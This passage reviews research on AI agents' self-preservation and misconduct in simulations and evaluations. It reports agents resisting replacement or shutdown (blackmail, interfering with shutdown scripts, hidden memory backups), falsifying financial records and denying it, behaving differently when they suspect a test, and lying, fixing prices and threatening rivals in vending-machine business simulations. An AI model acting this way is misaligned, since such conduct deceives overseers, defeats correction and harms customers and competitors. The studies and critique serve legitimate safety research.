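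An index of inequality between agents was 0.085 higher in the Allocator worlds. However, fewer attempts to allocate work failed, and agents were less likely to go a long time without work. An allocator can favour its supporters, but it also decides each day who does what, which six agents may not be able to agree on by discussion.

It also has places to trade. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of solving a hard puzzle, a place is worth 6.8 units to it, more than two days' charges. In one world, agent A5 asked A4 for its vote and offered it one of the three places and first choice of puzzle type in return. A5 won but gave the places to A2, A6 and A1. It later told A4, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

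Deals like this are coalitions over access to work, unlike the price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena. They are also easy to overcount. A simple search of the agents' messages found 169 possible promises, but many were only requests or hypothetical remarks. Zhang and Shang therefore relied on recorded sequences of events. They counted a vote exchange only if one agent made a conditional request, the other voted for the requester, the requester won, and the promised work followed, in that order. They counted a broken promise only if the winner controlled the places, filled them, and withheld the promised one even though the other agent had met every condition.

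Other simulations also contain far more offers than completed deals. Agents in the Grok town in *Emergence World* made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Akkil and colleagues could verify only two purchases across all five towns, and in one of those the recipient publicly rejected and returned the payment.

Vote trading does not need a threat to survival either. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents play a game in which each receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every five rounds the group elects a manager, who can reward and punish the others. The agents cannot go bankrupt and are instructed to maximise their own earnings.

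When the manager received no salary, only the Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals. When the manager earned 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also offered them, and the Qwen agents' rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 turns. GPT-4o agents made none in either case. Among the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward, both sides kept their word in only 18%. Voters broke 39% and managers 33%. Without an enforceable contract, a manager who has already won has little reason to pay, so a voter who expects this has little reason to vote as agreed.

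### Removing the word "survive"

To test whether the sharing depended on the instruction to survive, Zhang and Shang made three changes to their worlds. One removed the survival goal. Another replaced political terms with neutral ones, in case words such as "leader" prompted the agents to act out politics. The third made energy symbolic, so agents still had a balance but running out no longer stopped them.

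The table compares each change with the same four unchanged worlds, two for each model family. The first four rows are totals. The last row is the longest time an agent went without a place while puzzles were available, averaged over worlds.

| | Unchanged | No "survive" | Neutral terms | Symbolic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 41 | 46 | 47 | 1 |
| Transfers that kept the recipient running | 12 | 14 | 16 | 0 |
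| Loans | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promises of access to work | 9 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Longest exclusion from work (days) | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 7.8 |

Removing the word "survive" had little effect on giving. Agents made slightly more transfers than before, and slightly more of those kept another agent running. This is good evidence that the instruction did not produce the gifts. The agents could still learn from the rules that energy runs out and what happens when it does, which seems to have been enough. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also relied on the rules of its simulated world and set no explicit survival objective in its system prompt.

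Agents also kept giving when the terms were neutral. Promises fell from 9 to 2, perhaps because political language encourages political bargaining, but the numbers are too small to tell.

Loans are the exception, because they almost disappeared under all three changes, including the two that left the threat of insolvency in place. All 12 loans in the unchanged worlds came from the two GPT worlds. Those two groups of agents may have developed a habit of lending that other groups running on the same model did not. Even so, the loans do not support the claim that the wording made no difference.

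### When energy stops mattering

Making energy symbolic had by far the largest effect. Transfers fell from 41 to 1, and no agent needed rescuing because none could run out. The agents gave energy when the recipient needed it to continue. If they had given it merely because a transfer tool was available or because sharing seemed polite, they would have kept giving when energy was symbolic.

Instrumental reasoning predicts this result, which is hard to attribute to selection because one model family ran all the agents in each comparison and successful strategies did not spread by copying. But the result concerns help for others more than self-preservation. An agent might keep a neighbour running to gain a future ally, or because its training taught it to be helpful, and the transfers alone do not show which. A useful further experiment would make the recipient unable to repay, vote or work.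 An agent that gave for its own benefit would then stop, while one that gave out of generosity might continue.

Agents kept competing for work even though they no longer had any use for the energy it earned. Promises of access rose from 9 to 36, and the longest exclusion nearly doubled. If agents competed for puzzles only to keep running, they should have competed less. They may have continued because developers train language models to complete tasks, or because they treated the balance as a score.

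Part of the increase may occur simply because agents can stay active longer when energy is symbolic. In an ordinary world, an agent without income stops before the thirteenth daily charge, and each departure leaves fewer rivals for the remaining places. With symbolic energy, all six can compete for the full 25 days, so they have more elections in which to make promises and more time to go without work. A fair comparison would count promises per living agent per day.

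Even with this correction, survival would not explain all of the competition. Of the two kinds of coalition, only the one based on gifts depended on the threat of insolvency. The symbolic worlds count against reading the vote trading as a survival strategy, though an observer could easily have read it that way from the ordinary worlds alone, where work brought energy and energy kept agents running.

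Zhang and Shang's agents also had no long-term task, such as the archive translation, that they had to survive to finish. The experiment therefore cannot show that they valued staying in operation as a means to an end. To test that, researchers would have to assign such a task and promise some of the agents a successor.

### When a group cannot keep everyone

Zhang and Shang's agents could delay one another's insolvency but could not earn enough to prevent it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied a group in a similar position that could vote on who had to leave. Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch falls to 28 units a round, enough for exactly four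 agents.

The agents can propose laws, written as short programs, and pass them by majority vote. Across the standard games, 17% of proposed laws would visibly have removed a named member. The agents passed only 1.6% of these, compared with 35% of the laws that limited catches. In the harshest version, one run in 40 reached the end without an agent dropping out through poverty.

Votes on these laws show self-preservation more directly than gifts do. An agent sometimes wrote a general rule for removing members and then learned from a test run whom it would remove. In seven of eight models, agents were less willing to vote for their own law when it would remove them than when it would remove someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own law 85% of the time when it would remove someone else and 3% of the time when it would remove them. Concern for the group doesn't easily explain this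 difference, because the law was equally useful to the group in both cases, at least if the members were equally productive.

Reserves reduced the conflict. Rehm gave some groups a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for the whole game, but the agents had to pass a law to distribute it. Proposals to remove members almost vanished, and ten of 40 groups finished with all five agents. Most groups still failed despite having enough in the treasury, because they also had to agree to use it.

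In a separate test, Rehm had models vote on a fixed law that would permanently remove the voter, and varied a short note added to the prompt. Under the worst scarcity, approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note, and appeals to the community made models much more willing to remove themselves. When fish were plentiful, the same notes changed approval by less than 10 percentage points.

This is consistent with the small effect of deleting "survive", because the two tests change different things. Zhang and Shang removed a goal that the agents could largely infer from their situation. Rehm gave agents notes on how to weigh their own survival against other people's interests, which the situation leaves open. Agents may therefore need no instruction to notice that running out matters, while an instruction can still determine what they will give up to avoid it. This is mildly encouraging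 for an operator, although if one sentence can suppress a tendency, another can presumably restore it.

### Two model families

GPT and DeepSeek worlds differed greatly, which the totals in Zhang and Shang's table don't show. At least 39 of the 41 transfers in the unchanged worlds took place in the two GPT worlds, as did all 12 transfers that kept a recipient running. Making energy symbolic cut transfers by 19.5 per GPT world but by only 0.5 per DeepSeek world, where there had been almost none. The entire increase in promises came from DeepSeek agents. The evidence that real consequences produce mutual support therefore comes mainly from two GPT worlds and their symbolic counterparts, while the evidence that political competition continues without those consequences comes largely from DeepSeek.

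This result fits poorly with a claim about convergence. The two model families faced the same charges and scarce work, yet one mostly gave and lent energy while the other mostly traded promises. Each response could be a sensible way to cope with scarcity, and the theory does not require all agents to choose the same one. But if models differ this much, an operator cannot predict their behaviour from the situation alone.

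The choice of model also mattered in a much larger simulation. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a model of a Nepalese lakeside town. Replacing a Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they measured across nine matched pairs of runs, while deleting the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any of them. When 20 randomly chosen Qwen agents received a cash gift, about 97% of it was still unspent almost two weeks later. Results also varied by model in *Emergence World*, where some towns kept all ten agents and others lost every one, although Akkil and colleagues report only one representative run for each model.

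The agents may still be imitating people, since the human writing used to train both GPT and DeepSeek models contains many examples of loans, campaign promises and apologies for broken promises. The symbolic worlds rule out only the crudest form of imitation, in which agents act generously whatever the stakes. The agents could also be imitating stories in which people share food when a neighbour is starving and keep it when nobody is hungry.

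Training text can influence choices of this kind. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then described situations in which an AI could either act as its developers intended or do something useful for many misaligned goals, such as preserving itself, acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. On one set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding invented accounts of well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. The models were small and only picked between two written answers, so the percentages may not carry over to agents managing a real balance. But all the models faced the same situations and incentives, and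 their choices still depended heavily on their training text.

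## Sugarscape and a failing company: when staying in operation conflicts with the task

Zhang and Shang's agents had no task to finish, so staying in operation could not conflict with one. Two other experiments create that conflict. In one, an agent must cross lethal ground to follow its instructions. In the other, an agent has to report a company's losses, although the company will dismiss it if the losses continue.

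### Energy on a grid

Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which simple programs gather food on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami rebuilt it in 2025 with language models making each agent's decisions. Moving one square uses 2 units of energy, and staying put or sending a message uses 1. An energy source provides 50. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to create an offspring. An agent dies when its energy runs out. The prompt gives the agents these rules but no goal.

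When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so often that the population grew exponentially. Reproducing doesn't help the parent keep running, and it uses as much energy as three food sources provide. In another run, an agent wrote about maintaining "colony viability", although the rules never mention a colony. These agents seem to have been imitating animals more than reasoning about how to survive longer.

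### Killing under scarcity

To test behaviour under scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, and killing the other would at best double that. They repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

A separate test sent a single agent north to collect treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed poison in the other, where the prompt warned that stepping on the poison would kill the agent "soon". The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked and the share in which they followed the instruction to cross the poison.

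| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Took the lethal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Every figure is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model. With so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's between the two wordings would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

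Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" version as a sign that its attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct. It is at least as plausible that the model chooses whatever behaviour suits the kind of situation the prompt describes. Most models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of its six trials.

Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain the attacks, because the agents had no goal that required them to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive.

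### A task with a lethal route

If each model had six trials, agents failed to follow the instruction in 17 of 48 trials with poison on the route and in 3 of 48 without it. All three failures without poison came from GPT-4o-mini, so its low score with poison is weak evidence of self-preservation.

Refusing to enter the poison could also have been the right way to pursue the task. The three models that always went in got an average of 6.7 squares north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison seems to have killed them about halfway. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to go in if it expected to die before delivering it. It had to guess from the word "soon" whether it had enough time. A clearer test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die afterwards, since the task would then give it no reason to avoid the poison.

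The two tests also gave different results about which models protect themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away its energy but usually avoided the poison. A model with a general drive to survive should have protected itself in both tests.

### A company that loses money

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to read a fictional company's accounts and report its annual profit to the board. They told the agent in its prompt that the board would keep it if the company made money, but would replace it with another firm's product after consecutive losses. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in each of the next three. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a large Qwen3 model through the five years five times each.

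All 40 reports for the profitable years were correct. For the years with losses, the agents falsely reported a profit in 31 of 60 cases, and in 23 of those they also altered the underlying records. False reports rose from 7 out of 20 in the first losing year to 10 in the second and 14 in the third. When Lu and colleagues later asked the models whether they had changed the data, only GLM-4.5 admitted it.

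The threat of dismissal could explain the rise, since each further loss brings dismissal closer. But an agent that has already falsified one year's figures also has a reason to keep its later reports consistent with them.

More importantly, this comparison is between profitable and losing years, and the agent is threatened with dismissal in both. It has no case where the company loses money but the agent faces no such threat. Without one, it is hard to say how many of the false reports the threat caused, because an agent might also invent a profit to please the board. The prompt also contains a note, marked as secret, telling the agent that nobody monitors what it does with the raw data, and this may have contributed to the false reports as much as the threat did.

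In another test, Lu and colleagues warned the agent that it would also be dismissed if it failed to work fairly. GLM-4.5 then stopped falsifying reports, but Qwen3 still falsified them in one run out of five, DeepSeek in four and Gemini in all five. An agent that believed the secret note would have had little reason to heed the warning.

A false report can keep this agent running because its future depends on what the board believes. The archive translator would still have to pay its server bill if it falsified its accounts, although the false accounts might deceive a lender.

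### A thousand dilemmas

Lu and colleagues then built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 written dilemmas in which a model must either act ethically and face shutdown or protect itself by harming society. The threats include a superior competitor, a public backlash and an ethics board's decision. Only one threat, the bankruptcy of the organisation hosting the model, resembles running out of money.

For each dilemma, the model gives a public choice to show to users and a secret "inner" choice that nobody else will know about. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its secret ones. Grok 4 chose it in 68% of its secret answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 3%, but refused to answer about a third of the dilemmas. Within a model family, the more capable models tended to choose the harmful option more often.

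Lu and colleagues see the gap between public and secret answers as concealment, but asking for a secret thought that differs from the public one invites the model to invent a darker motive. Their later experiments, which asked three small models for a single choice, suggest that asking this way makes a large difference. In one version, they also added a note stressing that completing the mission was most important. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

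| Model | Secret choice | Single choice | Single choice with mission note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 6% | 14% |

For Llama, dropping the request for a secret thought cut the rate by more than 90%. The visible reasoning of some larger models is consistent with this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro secretly chose harm, its visible reasoning leaned towards that choice only 36% of the time. The model may have been hiding its motive in the visible reasoning too, or written the secret thought to fit the prompt.

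When Lu and colleagues removed the options from 50 dilemmas and let five models propose their own actions, between 70% and 94% of the responses were still harmful. However, this version kept the request for a secret thought, so it does not show what the models would have proposed without that request.

Like the company experiment, the benchmark has no version in which the threat is absent.

### The self-preservation persona vector

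As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in this space of numbers that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for self-preservation, researchers prompt the model to answer questions in a self-preserving way and then in the opposite way, and subtract the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other:

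$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{self-preserving}} - \bar{h}_{\text{not self-preserving}}$$

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer, and the bar means an average over many answers. The projection of an answer's activations onto *v* measures how far they lie in the self-preserving direction.

Lu and colleagues calculated the vector for the three small models and found that a randomly chosen harmful answer had a higher projection than a randomly chosen safe one 78% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. The vector could therefore serve as a warning signal, but it would raise many false alarms.

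They also used the vector to change behaviour, a technique called activation steering. At each step of the answer, they added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

A negative *c* pushes the model away from the trait. For Qwen3-8B, setting *c* to −2 reduced harmful choices from 8.8% to 3.1%, and setting it to +2 raised them to 29.2%. The same settings changed the other two models' rates of harmful choices by about one percentage point. Larger values damaged the output. At +4, Qwen3-8B repeated itself endlessly in more than 60% of its answers.

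Steering gives good evidence that this direction affects Qwen3-8B's choices, because changing the activations changed what the model did. The steering results do not explain why a threat would activate the trait. Because the vector comes from answers written on request in a self-preserving style, it could equally represent a character the model plays or a conclusion it reaches by reasoning.

### The 2025 replacement tests

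The best-known tests of this kind came from Anthropic in June 2025. They put each of 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the company would replace the model later that day, and they included information the model could use to blackmail the executive responsible. The model had no money at stake, and a person decided to shut it down.

Anthropic's design includes the comparison that the company experiment lacks. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, no model resorted to blackmail. Anthropic also varied the successor. In one version, the model had an assigned goal that its successor would not share. In another, it had no assigned goal, and emails said that the successor would have the same priorities. These are the blackmail rates for some of the models:

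| Model | Successor with opposing goals | Successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

Averaged over all 16 models, the rate fell from 62% to 33%.

### How 2026 models score

Newer Claude models do far better on these tests. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, so those two models may have learned only how to behave in such scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored zero without that training, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement.

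Other tests still find self-preservation in 2026 models. The wide spread between models in the SurvAIval benchmark shows that the improvement is uneven. Zhang and colleagues also found that in 43% of self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca, 2026) had 23 models judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. For most models, the assigned role overrode the merits of the upgrade more than 40% of the time. As the current system, they made up costs of switching that they dismissed as the successor.

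*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to accept shutdown gracefully but instead made a public backup of its memory files. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly kept another copy. This single case from a search for failures shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it does.

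### Reasoning from a goal

Chin (2026) argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that such behaviour follows from giving a capable system a goal, tools and an awareness of its situation. This argument applies Omohundro's chess-robot argument to language models.

The replacement tests offer the best support for this explanation. GPT-4.1 often used blackmail when its successor would work against its goal and never did so when the successor shared the company's priorities. An agent that values its operation only as a means should behave this way. Claude Opus 4 fits the explanation much less well, because its behaviour barely changed when the successor shared the company's priorities. In some of its transcripts, the model expressed distrust of the description of the successor, which would give it a goal-based reason to resist. In other transcripts, models simply asserted that self-preservation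 mattered. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed the successor and removed the model's assigned goal at the same time.

The mission note in SurvivalBench seems to support goal reasoning too, since it increased harmful choices more than notes about the model's value to society or long-term benefits did. But the note also includes a warning that after shutdown the model will become "nothing more than an inactive, useless entity", so it appeals to dread of death as well as to the task.

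In SurvAIval, agents gave both kinds of reason for preserving themselves, citing their own fate in some cases and the task in others. Zhang and colleagues lowered eight pressures one at a time, including how severe the consequence was and how likely the work was to fail without the agent. Threatening the agent with restriction instead of deletion cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. It was also the only change that reduced cases where agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced cases where they cited the task. The agents' explanations may not match what drove them, but if the explanations were arbitrary, it would be odd for different pressures to affect the two kinds.

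More reasoning does not always produce more self-preservation. Migliarini and colleagues found that giving models more computation before answering partly reduced their self-preservation bias. The models' task was to choose the better software, so careful reasoning from that goal should favour a good replacement.

A model might also resist shutdown without thinking about survival. Chin recounts tests by Palisade Research, a safety research group, in which a shutdown script interrupted models while they were solving maths problems. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Palisade suggested that training which rewards correct final answers may teach models to work around obstacles, in which case a model would treat a shutdown script much like a software bug.

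### Imitation of human stories

Kutasov and colleagues think their models treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in fiction would. They think this happened because Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so the model relied on what it had learned from general text when it acted as an agent.

Two of their results support this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though its goals and options were the same. Training models on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, mixed with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. If an agent resisted replacement purely because of its assigned goal, this training should not have changed its behavior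 so much.

Still, training that reduces a behavior does not always reveal its cause. A small set of conversations in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas worked even better than the stories, even though the AI faces no threat in them. Perhaps any training that strengthens a model's ethical reasoning would lower the rate, wherever the original tendency came from.

Training can also make models favor staying in operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single replies that treat continued operation as worth preserving, for example because shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models then argued against shutdown in longer conversations about situations the training had not covered. The training text used goal-based arguments, and a model trained on many such arguments may repeat them without having worked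 them out, so it is hard to tell imitation from reasoning in a transcript.

Changing the character in the prompt has an effect similar to changing the training text. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that giving GPT-4.1 the role of a principal reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 11% in one version of Anthropic's scenario. This result fits the imitation explanation well, but a new role also brings new duties, so it may change the goal the model reasons from.

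### Prompts that point to the expected act

In several of these experiments, the prompts did much to suggest misconduct. At every step, the Sugarscape agents had to fill in a form that included a line for attacking someone and questions about their feelings. The company agent learned from a secret note that nobody was monitoring its work on the data. When Lu and colleagues had a model write the SurvivalBench dilemmas, they told it to stress that the harmful option would be hard to detect and to leave out any bad consequences. Anthropic deliberately closed off every harmless way for the model to reach its goal, and repeatedly adjusted its prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often.

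A hint is not enough to produce the behaviour. In Anthropic's control version, the compromising information was still in the emails, but no model used it. Five of the eight Sugarscape models did not attack in the scarcity test, although their form had the same line for attacks. Rewording "attack and kill" as "attack" also made little difference in that test. The high rates are therefore better evidence of what models will do when a prompt combines a threat with an obvious opportunity than of how often they would look for such an opportunity themselves.

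*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. It rates self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

### Awareness of being tested

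A model may behave better when it recognises a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model classified it as an evaluation in 65% of runs and as real use in 21%. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it classified as an evaluation and in 55.1% of those it classified as real. This counts against the idea that models misbehave merely because they recognise the scenario as fiction and act it out. However, Anthropic did not control what the model concluded, so something else about those runs may have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour.

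The same awareness makes the recent scores of zero harder to trust. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report released with the model), in which Anthropic declines to publish full results for the blackmail tests because the model so often said it was being tested.

Researchers can partly get around this by suppressing the activations linked to suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and, in some cases, misbehave more. Lynch and colleagues report that it raised the blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. If the suppression fully removed the model's awareness of the test, that awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement since Claude Opus 4. If some awareness remained, the blackmail rate without it could be higher than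 7%.

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project that it objected to, although nothing threatened its own operation. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test and in 4 of the 8 runs where it did not say this.

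## Vending-Bench Arena: bargaining and price agreements between AI businesses

In a business simulation, whether an agent continues depends on how well it trades, whereas in the replacement tests a person or a board decided. The best-known example is Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine and pays a daily fee. Its creator, the startup Andon Labs, also runs a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, where agents have bargained, fixed prices and broken their agreements.

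### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and charges it $2 a day. The agent looks up products with a search engine, emails wholesalers and orders stock. It then instructs a second program, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the vending machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson mainly wanted to measure whether models stay coherent over long periods, but also how well they acquire capital, which an AI system would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios.

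Vending-Bench 2 keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee, lasts a simulated year, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the only score is the agent's year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs.

Insolvency is a fairly mild threat here. An agent that did nothing could pay the fee for 250 days, and earning another $230 would cover the whole year. If an agent buys drinks at $1.50 and sells them at $2.15, selling one a day is enough. Even so, every model that Backlund and Petersson tested in 2025 went bankrupt in some runs.

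In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, while human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Agents could also report one another to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that every report received the same automatic reply and that the management never intervened.

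### Bargaining with suppliers

Agents bargain with suppliers in both versions, and some have lied to get a better price. Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it had also bought from the supplier's competitors, and the claim got it a 40% discount. Inc. magazine quotes an email in which the same agent mentioned much lower prices from other distributors, which Andon Labs found it had made up.

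An agent that invents a quote is claiming a better outside option than it has. In the bargaining models of the worked example, an outside offer raises the agent's share only if the agent would really take it, so a supplier who could check the quote would ignore it. But a simulated supplier run by a language model may simply believe the quote, so the 40% discount could be due as much to the supplier's gullibility as to the agent's bargaining skill.

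*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem. Its agents run online stores for a simulated year. Fixed rules decide every supplier's prices, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. Each honest supplier has a hidden minimum price and never sells below it, however well the buyer argues. Suppliers also concede less to buyers who concede quickly.

For one product, the normal retail price is ¥199.75, and the supplier opens at ¥149.81 but would go as low as ¥101.27. Fan and colleagues score a deal on a scale from 0 at the retail price to 1 at the supplier's minimum, so accepting the opening price scores about 0.5. The best bargainer of the 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.81, which would mean paying about ¥120 for this product. The worst, Kimi K2.6, averaged 0.60, or about ¥141.

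The agents were much worse at using what they had learned about a supplier. Once a supplier has sold something for ¥120, the buyer knows the supplier's minimum price is no higher than that and can start there next time. Yet 16 of the 18 models paid more on repeat orders than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. This may be partly because the simulation deletes an agent's oldest messages when its context fills up, and the agents used only 2.1% of their tool calls on the notes that survive this. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the Alibaba team that built the test, was the only model that clearly did better than random order.

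Agents rarely rejected a deal outright. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a sale, and the agent refused the deal in 72 of those. More often, agents stopped replying, as they did in about 11% of the negotiations they opened.

### Price agreements from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement in the Arena in early 2026. Claude World reports that it recruited all three of its rivals, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 approached one of them by saying that it was already coordinating with the GPT-5.2 agent. An invitation is more attractive when other sellers have already joined, because fewer are left who might undercut the agreed price.

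A model could win without fixing prices. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that GPT-5.5 won a round in April with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was promoting his own company's model, but he cited Andon Labs' results, and GPT-5.5 later beat two newer Claude models.

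The first of these was Claude Opus 4.8. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs reported that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. The company found none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 when playing alone, and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

Most of the problems that Andon Labs lists for Opus 4.8 are ordinary business mistakes rather than results of its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine nearly empty, and kept charging too much for Coke after customers stopped buying it. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and made it lose track of earlier events. Opus 4.8 also paid supplier prices about twice as high as Opus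 4.7 did, and some of that difference may have come from Opus 4.7's lies.

In one price-fixing agreement, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also enforced its agreements with threats. In another case, it told a rival who had cut prices that it and a third seller had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival "would bleed out first" in a price war. A richer seller can make the same threat in the worked example, but the threat is weaker in the Arena because the $2 daily fee drains even an idle rival's cash very slowly.

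Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a price agreement, but Andon Labs thinks it did so to avoid punishment. In one case it called colluding "risky and probably against the rules". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on ethical grounds. If Andon Labs is right, Opus 4.8 could start accepting these agreements once it had evidence that nobody was enforcing the rules.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 10% of the time with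 so few runs.

Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. The share of its emails that tried to coordinate with rivals was also more than twice as high. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 still finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena.

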